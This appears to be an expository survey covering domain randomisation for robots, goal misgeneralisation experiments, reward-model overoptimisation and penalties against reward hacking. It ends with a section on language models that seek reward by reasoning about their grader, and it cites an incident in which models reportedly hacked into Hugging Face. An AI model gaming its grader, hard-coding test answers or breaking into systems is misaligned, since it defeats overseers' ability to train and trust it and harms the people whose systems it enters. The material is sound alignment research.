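OpenAI's robot hand provides one of the clearest physical comparisons of training with and without randomisation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2020) trained policies in simulation to make the hand turn a block to one target orientation after another. They counted how many targets it reached in a row, up to a maximum of 50. Over ten trials, the median was 13 for a policy trained with randomisation and 0 for one trained without it, a difference large enough for ten trials to establish.

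### Ranges that widen automatically

OpenAI's researchers next gave the hand a harder task. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used existing software to work out which moves would solve the cube, so the policy only had to carry them out. They replaced hand-chosen ranges with an algorithm called automatic domain randomisation.

1. Each parameter starts at a single value, so there is no variation at first.
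2. For a test episode, the algorithm picks one parameter and sets it to the top or bottom of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
3. It records the policy's performance, keeping separate results for each end of each range.
4. When it has enough results for one end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, that end moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the end moves inwards.
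5. Training continues throughout, on environments drawn from the current ranges.

Suppose friction varies between 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal value. If the hand does well enough at 1.1, the top of the range might move to 1.12, while the bottom stays where it is. Training therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves, and engineers do not have to guess how wide each range should be, although they still have to choose which parameters to vary. The algorithm measures performance only in simulation, so it cannot detect whether a wider range makes success on the real hand more likely.

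In ten trials of a fixed sequence of moves as long as a full scramble, the best policy got at least halfway in six trials and finished in two. The cube contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces. Since the block experiments, the researchers had also added rubber to the hand's fingertips, made its tendons more durable and improved the simulator, so the progress from block to cube was not due to automatic widening alone.

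### Better simulators

Improving the simulator made a large difference by itself. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and found that the joints moved differently. In the old simulator, the two outer joints of a finger turned by roughly the same amount, whereas in the real hand, as in a human one, the nearer segment bends first. They added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, then adjusted the model until its joint positions matched the recordings as closely as possible. They report that this improved performance significantly. Varying the hand's mass or friction would probably not have had the same effect, because the old model had the wrong structure.

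Work on four-legged robots supports the same conclusion. According to He and Xu, J. Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomised dynamics alone did not get a quadruped walking outside the simulator. They first had to improve the model of its motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the usual motor equations with a network trained to imitate the real motors. Policies trained with that network worked straight away on a real ANYmal quadruped, and could get the robot up after a fall.

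Randomised dynamics may not be necessary. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2021) trained a Laikago quadruped in simulation without them. The real robot then walked with various gaits and at various speeds without adapting its policy. This is consistent with the result for OpenAI's hand. A hand turning a block makes and breaks many small contacts, which are hard to model, so its simulator probably had more errors for randomisation to compensate for.

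Chen and colleagues note that engineers usually build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it before they randomise anything. Their transfer theorem requires the real environment to be among the simulated ones or close to one of them, which calibration helps to ensure. A successful deployment after both steps is evidence for calibration and randomisation together.

Other methods use real data to correct the simulator or the ranges of its parameters. SimOpt adjusts the distribution of parameters until simulated movements match real ones, much like the method Fickinger and colleagues analysed. ASAP learns a correction to a humanoid's simulated actions from its real movements, then trains the policy further with that correction. A racing drone that beat human world champions in 2023 also learned in a simulator corrected with data from real flights.

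Soft materials are difficult for both remedies, because engineers cannot see the properties that matter or easily measure them. He and Xu cite an experiment in which Matas and colleagues randomised images and physics to train a robot arm to handle cloth. The real arm succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts at the easiest task, but in only about 40 per cent at folding the cloth diagonally and 47 per cent at hanging it up. Across several such studies, He and Xu found that increasing the randomisation narrowed the gap between simulation and reality the least.

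### A bicycle robot on a mountain trail

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot on 46 kilometres of computer-generated trail. They varied the robot's grip, mass, balance and joint friction, pushed it at random, and added noise to its sensor readings. They then tested it on a real 969-metre mountain-bike trail in Zurich, where it steered using its own cameras and laser scanners.

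The robot made 79 runs over four days in April and May. Leaving out the second day, the median run was about 74 metres and the longest 242. No run covered the whole trail, but six selected runs together covered 946 metres at an average of 3.26 metres per second. On the upper part of the trail, the robot was about 2.3 times as fast as an earlier version steered by a person.

On the second day, the researchers stopped after ten runs. New leaves and flowers had changed the look of the trail since the first day, and the vision system marked as impassable 12 per cent of the path the robot took, up from 3 per cent. The median run was 25 metres on the lower part of the trail and 6 on the upper. Before the next test, the researchers recorded new footage, retrained the part of the vision system that labels the trail, and added a method for filling gaps in the map.

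Jenelten and colleagues classified the 67 runs on the other three days that ended in failure:

- In 23, the robot left the trail, because it failed to correct for a disturbance or because the vision system had drawn the edges of the trail too generously.
- In 20, a wheel slipped, usually on dry gravel. The researchers had varied the grip in training and kept the range on the cautious side.
- In 14, it hit something narrow, such as a root or a thin trunk, that was too small to show up on its map.
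- In 10, the map was wrong, often because it showed tall grass or branches as solid walls.

The last two groups make up more than a third of the failures. Randomised physics could not have prevented the failures in these groups, because it does not help a robot avoid an obstacle missing from its map.

How the simulator draws random values also matters. A tyre has one friction coefficient while it grips and an equal or lower one once it slides. By default, the simulator drew both from the same range and, if the sliding value was higher, lowered it to the gripping value. This happens in half of all draws, so half the simulated tyres would have lost no grip when they began to slide. Jenelten and colleagues instead drew the sliding value first and then a gripping value at least as high.

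They also trained a policy without randomisation or sensor noise and compared it in simulation with one trained with both. The table gives the percentage of 4,000 simulated robots that survived at each level of difficulty.

| Trail difficulty | With randomisation and noise | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 94 | 95 |
| 1 | 93 | 97 |
| 2 | 92 | 97 |
| 3 | 86 | 94 |
| 4 (hardest) | 78 | 88 |

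In simulation, the policy trained without randomisation or noise survived more often at every level, because the simulator had no randomisation or noise either and so matched its training exactly. On the real robot, such policies caused strong vibrations and immediate falls, so an engineer who used the simulated test to pick a policy would have picked the wrong one.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation, because the researchers also removed sensor noise. A policy trained without that noise might well overreact to it and make the robot vibrate. The researchers trained each policy only once and do not report how many times they tried the unrandomised ones on the real robot. They slightly widened the randomisation ranges before the last day of testing, but the distance before a fall did not differ significantly from that on the first and third days. With only 21 to 24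 runs a day, they could have missed a moderate effect.

### Why wide ranges make robots cautious

A policy trained over a range of conditions has to choose actions that work reasonably well across all of them. Suppose a bicycle robot takes a corner with a radius of 3 metres. To stay upright at speed $v$, it needs a friction coefficient of at least

$$\mu=\frac{v^2}{gr},$$

where $r$ is the radius of the corner and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The robot earns a reward equal to its speed if it stays up and nothing if it falls. It cannot measure the grip before it reaches the corner.

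| Friction in training | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Always 0.85 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 4.70 |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 3.84 |

With either range, the best policy takes the corner at the highest speed that is safe at the lowest friction. Going faster earns more reward on surfaces with good grip, but the extra falls lose more reward than the extra speed gains. If the real friction is 0.85, a robot trained on the widest range gives up nearly a quarter of its possible speed, the same kind of loss as the detour on the cliff grid. If the real friction is 0.6, the caution is worthwhile because both faster robots would fall.

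Caution can also protect a robot from errors in its simulator. On an indoor course with a ramp, a gap and a staircase, one simulated strategy was to jump slowly and let the rear wheel hit the edge of the stairs. On the real robot, this burst tyres and broke rims, and in some cases the carbon frame. Jenelten and colleagues spent several months adjusting the randomisation and the course until the policy was cautious enough to avoid such failures but could still finish. It then succeeded in 99 per cent of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. If the real success rate were also 99 per cent, the chance of two or more failures in ten runs would be less than one in 200, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

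Jenelten and colleagues conclude that "generalization costs speed". A policy trained on a scanned copy of the upper trail completed every run in simulation and averaged 5.57 metres per second, compared with 3.26 for the general policy on the real trail. But the simulated trail was smoothed and had no vegetation, so the difference does not measure how much speed is lost by training a general policy. The researchers did not test the specialised policy outdoors and expected that it would probably fail there.

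When a robot behaves too cautiously, He and Xu recommend checking whether the ranges are too broad. In simulation tests, the widest ranges have often not been the best. For abrupt failures, He and Xu suggest comparing real and simulated movements to find what the simulator leaves out.

### Adapting during use

A robot that can estimate how slippery the ground is does not need to treat every surface as if it were the most slippery. He and Xu describe several methods that estimate such conditions from the robot's recent experience. In one, by Lee and colleagues, a teacher policy first learns in simulation with access to the exact terrain. A student policy learns to imitate the teacher using only past readings from the robot's own body sensors, which are all a real robot has. An ANYmal robot controlled by the student policy crossed varied terrain without training in the real world.

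In rapid motor adaptation, a small network explicitly estimates conditions such as friction or the load the robot is carrying. It encodes them as a short list of numbers, based on the robot's recent states and actions, and the policy uses this list to choose its actions. A small quadruped using this method adapted within a fraction of a second. A later system used a transformer to control a humanoid robot walking outdoors. The transformer adjusted to disturbances using only the robot's recent history, without changing its weights.

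These methods complement varied training, because a network can learn to recognise slippery ground only if it has trained on it. Akkaya and colleagues gave the policy controlling their robot hand a memory and found clear signs that it learned about its surroundings during use. They attribute this to the combination of memory and ever-widening ranges of simulated conditions. Theory supports that explanation, since Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee for randomised training that depends on the policy being able to use its history.

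The bicycle robot's policy has almost no memory. It uses only the current sensor readings, the map and its own last action, so it cannot slow down for a corner because it slipped on an earlier one. Memory might have prevented some of the 20 slips, though a bicycle that has to slide on loose gravel to detect it may already be falling. Adaptation works best when the robot can learn about its surroundings without risking a serious failure.

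### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

It would be safer to detect conditions outside the training range before deployment. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, do this with several critics that estimate the same action-values. They train the critics to be accurate on data from familiar simulated conditions and to deviate from the usual training targets on data from slightly wider conditions. Strong disagreement between the critics then indicates unfamiliar conditions.

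The researchers apply the critics to a small set of recordings from the place where the robot will work. If the critics disagree by more than a set threshold, the algorithm adds the wider conditions to the familiar ones, widens the range again, trains the policy further and repeats the check. When disagreement falls below the threshold, the policy is ready to deploy. Unlike the automatic widening used for the robot hand, this method uses real data to determine when to stop. If disagreement never falls, Danesh and colleagues advise engineers to recheck what they are randomising or the recordings.

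Critics can all be wrong in the same way, so their agreement does not prove safety. Danesh and colleagues support the method with a proposition that any change in the environment's parameters outside the training range must change the true values by at least a proportional amount. This cannot hold in general, because changing the mass of a box that the robot never touches, for example, has no effect on any value. The recordings also have to include the conditions that cause trouble. Data from a dry week would not reveal problems caused by wet weather.

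The bicycle robot has a detector for unfamiliar images that runs while it is moving. Its vision system turns each image into a set of features, compresses them and tries to reconstruct them. Where part of an image is reconstructed poorly, it probably shows something unlike the training images, and the robot gives that part less weight in its map. Even without this signal, the same design labelled 35 per cent of obstacle pixels as safe to drive over in photographs of unfamiliar obstacles on city roads, compared with 60 and 69 per cent for two standard networks. Indoors, the signal kept the map consistent through fast turns. However, giving doubtful images less weight does not show the robot where the trail is, and when spring changed the trail's appearance, the vision system had to be retrained on new footage to improve the map.

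### How many studies isolate the cause

For each of 185 papers on robot learning, He and Xu graded how well the paper supported one main claim. Of the 43 claims about moving from simulation to reality, 34 rested on a comparison in which only the transferred element differed. Only three of the 43 also reported both the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied. They found no case among the 185 in which an independent group had repeated the original comparison.

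The figure of 34 is encouraging, but it covers every method for transferring from simulation to reality, including better simulators and adaptation. The grades also do not measure realism, so a comparison made entirely in simulation can score as high as one on a physical robot. The reviewers chose the papers themselves, and one person did most of the grading.

He and Xu suggest that engineers with a simulator but little real data should model whatever they can measure, randomise what remains uncertain and let the robot adapt from its recent history. They present this as a starting point that still needs testing, because few studies separate the effects of the three methods. Researchers could test the first two directly by training policies in a rough simulator and a calibrated one, each with and without randomisation, and running all four on the same robot. If randomisation mainly makes up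 for modelling errors, it should help the policies trained in the calibrated simulator much less.

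## Experiments in which a shortcut and the intended goal come apart

A better simulator or a wider range of training conditions can help a robot that has learned the right goal but handles the real world badly, though neither is likely to help one that has learned the wrong goal. Researchers study how agents learn the wrong goal by training them where a shortcut earns as much reward as the intended goal, then testing them where the two require different behaviour.

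Ordinary generalisation tests cannot show whether an agent has learned the shortcut instead of the intended goal, because new levels from the same generator contain the same shortcut. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level.

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of every level. They tested the agents with the coin in a random place within reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

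The success rate alone understates this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at dodging monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, randomly placing the coin in a larger share of the levels each time. Doing so in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The levels' layouts had already varied widely, but this had not prevented the failure.

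The critic, the network that estimates value, gave much higher estimates near the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing it a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so neither had learned the intended goal.

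Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent in a small grid was pursuing the wrong goal or was simply incompetent. They calculated how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were following a fixed rule with no goal, averaging over many possible goals and rules. An agent that walked to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9 per cent of being goal-directed, compared with 7 per cent for one that got stuck from a new starting point. The method can determine precisely whether an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

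### Which variety helps

Varied training prevents this failure only if it includes environments where the shortcut doesn't achieve the goal. In CoinRun, that means varying the coin's position relative to the end of the level. Varying only the platforms, enemies and backgrounds makes an agent better at reaching the right-hand end, but doesn't teach it to go to the coin when the coin is somewhere else.

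The variation does not always need to cover every case. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere in the level. Mazes required wider variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese in the top-right corner, then let the cheese vary within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

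Some shortcuts are harder to anticipate. In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line, so nothing in training settled whether colour or shape mattered. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and earn reward. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

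An engineer who knows the shortcut can vary the feature it relies on, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin's position. A more useful method would find levels where the shortcut and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, even when the engineer doesn't know what the shortcut is.

### Regret as a guide to separating levels

An agent that follows a shortcut loses a lot of reward in levels where the shortcut and the intended goal require different behaviour, so its regret is high. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use this high regret to search for such levels. They prove two theorems, one about ordinary training and one about minimax regret.

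Suppose that each level is worth between 0 and 1 point and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the shortcut from the intended goal. A policy that always follows the shortcut loses nothing in the other levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy. For example, if 1 per cent of training levels are separating, a mouse that always runs to the corner can be within 0.01 points of perfect. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are separating and the mouse loses more than $C$ points in each, its average loss in deployment is more than $\beta C$. The theorem shows only that training can produce such a policy.

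Suppose minimax regret training finds a policy whose regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, even on the mixture of levels that is worst for it. The deployment levels are one possible mixture, so the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ on them, however rare they were in the original training set. This guarantee limits the size of the loss, whereas the general minimax regret guarantee concerned success and failure.

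The comparison between the theorems overstates the advantage of minimax regret, because the same $\varepsilon$ is much harder to achieve in the worst case than on average. A policy that fails completely in one level out of a million has an average loss of 0.000001 but a worst-case loss of 1. The second theorem therefore assumes that training has already solved much of the problem. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole level. If the agent cannot, every policy may have some unavoidable regret in certain levels, and training gives the agent no incentive to reduce regret below that amount in other levels. The agent could then keep following a shortcut wherever the resulting regret is below that amount.

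### Finding one level in 100,000

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the shortcut is to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. In the second, it is to go to the dish that the cheese usually sits on. The third has keys and chests. The researchers trained agents with between 0.001 and 10 per cent of levels separating the shortcut from the intended goal. They also trained agents with no such levels and with only such levels.

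Domain randomisation, which drew levels at random in those proportions, needed about 10 per cent separating levels in the corner and key worlds and about 1 per cent in the dish world. With fewer, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but competently followed the shortcut in separating ones. The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

Prioritised level replay and ACCEL, which keep levels with high estimated regret for further training, were usually more robust. In the corner world, every version avoided the failure when 1 per cent of levels were separating levels, and some did so with fewer. The algorithms trained on separating levels more often than the generator produced them, except in one case. The share of training on these levels fell as they became rarer, and every method except the best one eventually failed.

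The best method combined ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a separate program. It worked in all three worlds at every non-zero share of separating levels they tried. At the lowest share, and with their training settings, the generator would have produced only about 16 separating levels out of roughly 1.6 million in a run of 200 million steps. ACCEL could make good use of these few levels because its edits moved walls but left the cheese where it was, so edited copies of a separating level also separated the goals.

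The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step, but the extra time does not explain their advantage. In the dish world, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods with 200 million.

The share of separating levels an agent needs also depends partly on how prominently its input represents the shortcut and the goal. In the dish world, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's only once. When the input gave each position once, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even with few separating levels.

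### Where regret-based training failed

In the world with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate regret from experience. Its estimate was the highest score the agent had ever got on a level, minus the agent's current average on that level. For example, an agent busy collecting keys may never have opened more than one of a level's three chests. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero even though it could open two more, so the algorithm drops the level. With exact regret, ACCEL did well in this world too. Rutherford and colleagues found that regret was also hard to estimate in robot navigation, and the same difficulty can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

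An algorithm also cannot select separating levels that never appear. The main version of ACCEL failed when the training set contained none, because its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. A version whose edits could also move the cheese did not fail. But someone had to decide that the cheese could move, which is close to knowing the shortcut in advance.

When the researchers tried 122 cheese positions in a single maze, some agents that did well on average still failed at isolated positions. Sampling for Learnability might also have trouble with such positions, because it overlooks levels that the agent never solves. When they wrote their paper, Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no test of that method against goal misgeneralisation.

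Training that maximises the lowest score in any level failed even on ordinary levels, as expected from the earlier argument about unsolvable levels. In most runs in the corner world, about 80 per cent of the levels this method selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary levels the generator produced.

All of these methods require a correct reward in the levels that separate the shortcut from the intended goal. If the reward there also favours the shortcut, there is no regret to detect, and training on more of those levels reinforces the mistake. Sisask and colleagues' driving policy, which avoided a red-light penalty by driving around the stop line, shows how this can happen.

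### Too much of a flawed reward

When developers suspect a reward is flawed, they often use a KL penalty to keep the agent close to a reference policy. Language models are the main example. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is reliable mostly on answers like those it learned from.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation moves a language model away from its starting point. They used models from the GPT-3 series, which is now several generations old. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model instead of people to supply the "true" reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised language models against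 the smaller reward models.

The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the measured reward kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The reward returns to its starting level at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the peak came later and was higher. Picking the best of $n$ answers gave a slightly different curve, $d(a-bd)$. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

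At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted these results, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

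### Rare errors and small KL distances

Stopping early helps only if keeping the KL distance small also keeps the problem small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it may not. The result depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. A distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

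Suppose that errors larger than $t$ occur with probability $1/t^3$ in the reference model's answers. Errors above 1,000 then affect one answer in a billion. Now let a new policy give such answers 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behave like the reference. Its average measured reward rises by at least 10 points. If a policy raises the share of some answers from $q$ to a much larger but still small share $p$, the KL distance is about

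$$p\log\frac{p}{q},$$

which in this case is 0.16, or 0.15 in an exact calculation. The policy can do better still by making larger errors less often. The table compares this with a light-tailed case, in which errors larger than $t$ have probability $e^{-t}$. In every row, the measured reward rises by about 10 points or more.

| Size of error exploited | Share of answers | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
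|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| Over 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

When the reward errors have heavy tails, the KL distance shrinks towards zero while the measured gain remains. The new policy is no more useful than the reference, because nearly all its answers are the same as the reference's and the rest score highly only by mistake. When the errors have light tails, no policy can gain 10 points from them at a KL distance below about 7.6.

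The earlier result on penalties as insurance helps to explain this. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the protection for an action equals the logarithm of how much more likely the action has become. In the first row, the bad answers have become ten million times as likely, which protects against an error of 16 points, but the actual error is over 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. The two open reward models they tested both looked light-tailed. They also searched for answers with unusually high rewards, but giving the highest-scoring one they found 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL distance of 13.

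The heavy-tail result therefore shows a limit on what a KL penalty can guarantee, but it doesn't explain failures already observed. Bad policies with a small KL distance exist, but training might not find them. Capping the reward would also rule out the example in the table, but a cap can create a new flaw. A trading agent with capped rewards, for instance, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to an enormous one. Light tails are not enough for safety either. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed, probably because the errors were not independent of quality.

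### Penalties on the states visited

A KL penalty on actions has another weakness when an agent makes many decisions in a row, because small changes in its actions can add up to large changes in where it ends up. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and has a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one. Raising that chance to 2 per cent produces a KL divergence of only 0.004 in the good state, but an agent that previously spent half its time there may now spend only a third.

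Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They call these frequencies the occupancy measure, written $\mu$. They start from a measured reward $\tilde R$ whose correlation with the true reward $R$ is $r$ in the situations the reference policy $\pi_0$ meets. For any policy $\pi$ that stays within those situations, they prove

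$$G\ge\frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}.$$

Here $G$ is the new policy's gain in average true reward over the reference policy, and $\tilde G$ is its gain in average measured reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. $D$ is the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}-1$ over the situations the new policy encounters. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the measured reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty of the usual kind on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

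The experiments tested the method in five environments. In traffic control, the measured reward was average speed, and agents trained without a penalty blocked motorway slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely. In the pandemic simulator, the measured reward left out the political damage caused by restrictions. In the diabetes simulator, it gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes earned extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes looked watered from there. In the fifth environment, a chatbot was trained on a reward model, and a larger reward model provided the true reward.

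The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
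| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference policy. Penalising the states visited had the clearest advantage in the diabetes task. There, the penalties on actions let the agent give slightly too little insulin each time, which pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty on states and actions achieved 86 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only 11 per cent, although a KL penalty on states alone did somewhat better, with a reward of −10.24. In traffic, however, the $\chi^2$ penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either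 penalty on actions.

These results are better than a developer could expect in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. Their theory suggests a strength based on the correlation $r$, but estimating $r$ also requires some true rewards for the reference policy's behaviour. But penalties on states worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so the exact strength may matter less for them.

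For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because its answer does not affect which question it gets. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations with users.

Kwa and colleagues note that moving a KL penalty from actions to states does not remove the heavy-tail problem. Replacing KL with $\chi^2$ helps with some heavy tails. In the earlier example, the $\chi^2$ divergence rises from about 100,000 in the first row to a billion in the last, while the KL distance shrinks. But if errors larger than $t$ had probability $1/t^{1.5}$, the $\chi^2$ divergence would fall from about 3 to 0.03. The variance of the errors would then be infinite, so the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses standard deviations, would not apply.

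### What the reference policy has to provide

Each of these penalties relies on a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. Laidlaw and colleagues count an agent as exploiting the reward only if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their work and uses the same definition. If the reference policy gives patients dangerous doses, an agent can also be dangerous without counting as exploiting the reward.

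The guarantee also covers only agents that stay within the situations the reference policy visits, so it excludes any better policy that has to go beyond them. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy stays within those situations but their formula still cannot guarantee any improvement. They can guarantee a nearly optimal result if the reference policy is already nearly optimal and so has little room to improve.

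A reference policy can also have learned the shortcut. Suppose developers use a mouse that always runs to the corner as the reference, then train it further in mazes where the cheese has moved. Even with a correct reward, a strong penalty would keep the mouse on its old route, and the guarantee would not cover a route to cheese in a part of the maze the reference never visits.

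## Whether varied training teaches models to seek reward

Engineers can train a model out of a shortcut by adding levels where the shortcut fails, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun. This doesn't work when the shortcut is to do whatever gets rewarded. A language model may know that its answers are scored during training by a grader, which is a program or another model. If it works out what the grader rewards and does that, it scores well in every environment, including any that engineers added to expose shortcuts. Some researchers argue that adding environments even makes models more likely to learn this strategy.

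### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from reward-seeking. An agent that spins a boat in circles because this earns points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. A language model might seek reward but still behave as intended if it notices that it could pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, then decides against it because a grader would probably catch this.

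The same model may behave badly when it expects no grader, or expects one it can fool. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that varied training may be unable to remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets a high reward whether or not it shares the designers' goal, so the reward gives no signal for changing it. Algorithms that search for high-regret levels would not help either, because they calculate regret from the same reward.

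### The argument from transfer

The 2026 post *Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to argue that variety favours reward-seeking. The argument has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning makes a pattern of reasoning more common if it tends to earn more reward than the alternatives.
2. Early in training, a model that reasons about its grader earns more, on average, than one that relies on what it has learned about the particular task.
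3. Skills learned for one environment help little in others.
4. When training reinforces reasoning about the grader in one environment, the model also does more of it in others.

If all four hold, every added environment strengthens the same tendency to reason about the grader, while the model has to learn its task skills from scratch in each one.

The post divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that do not. The expected reward in environment $i$ is then

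$$\mathbb{E}[R_i]=p_i\,s_i^{\text{seek}}+(1-p_i)\,s_i^{\text{local}},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s_i^{\text{seek}}$ is the average reward of such attempts, and $s_i^{\text{local}}$ is the average reward of the others. All three change during training. The probability $p_i$ rises while reward-seeking earns more. Each skill improves with practice, so the skill the model uses more often improves faster, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts with an advantage that local skill is slow to close, or because the model gets better at it unusually quickly.

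Training in many environments also favours patterns that transfer better between them. Suppose each update towards a pattern in one environment has a fraction $c$ of its effect in every other. A model training in $N$ environments at once then learns the pattern $1+(N-1)c$ times as fast as it would in one. For 100 environments, that is about 90 times as fast if $c=0.9$, but only twice as fast if $c=0.01$.

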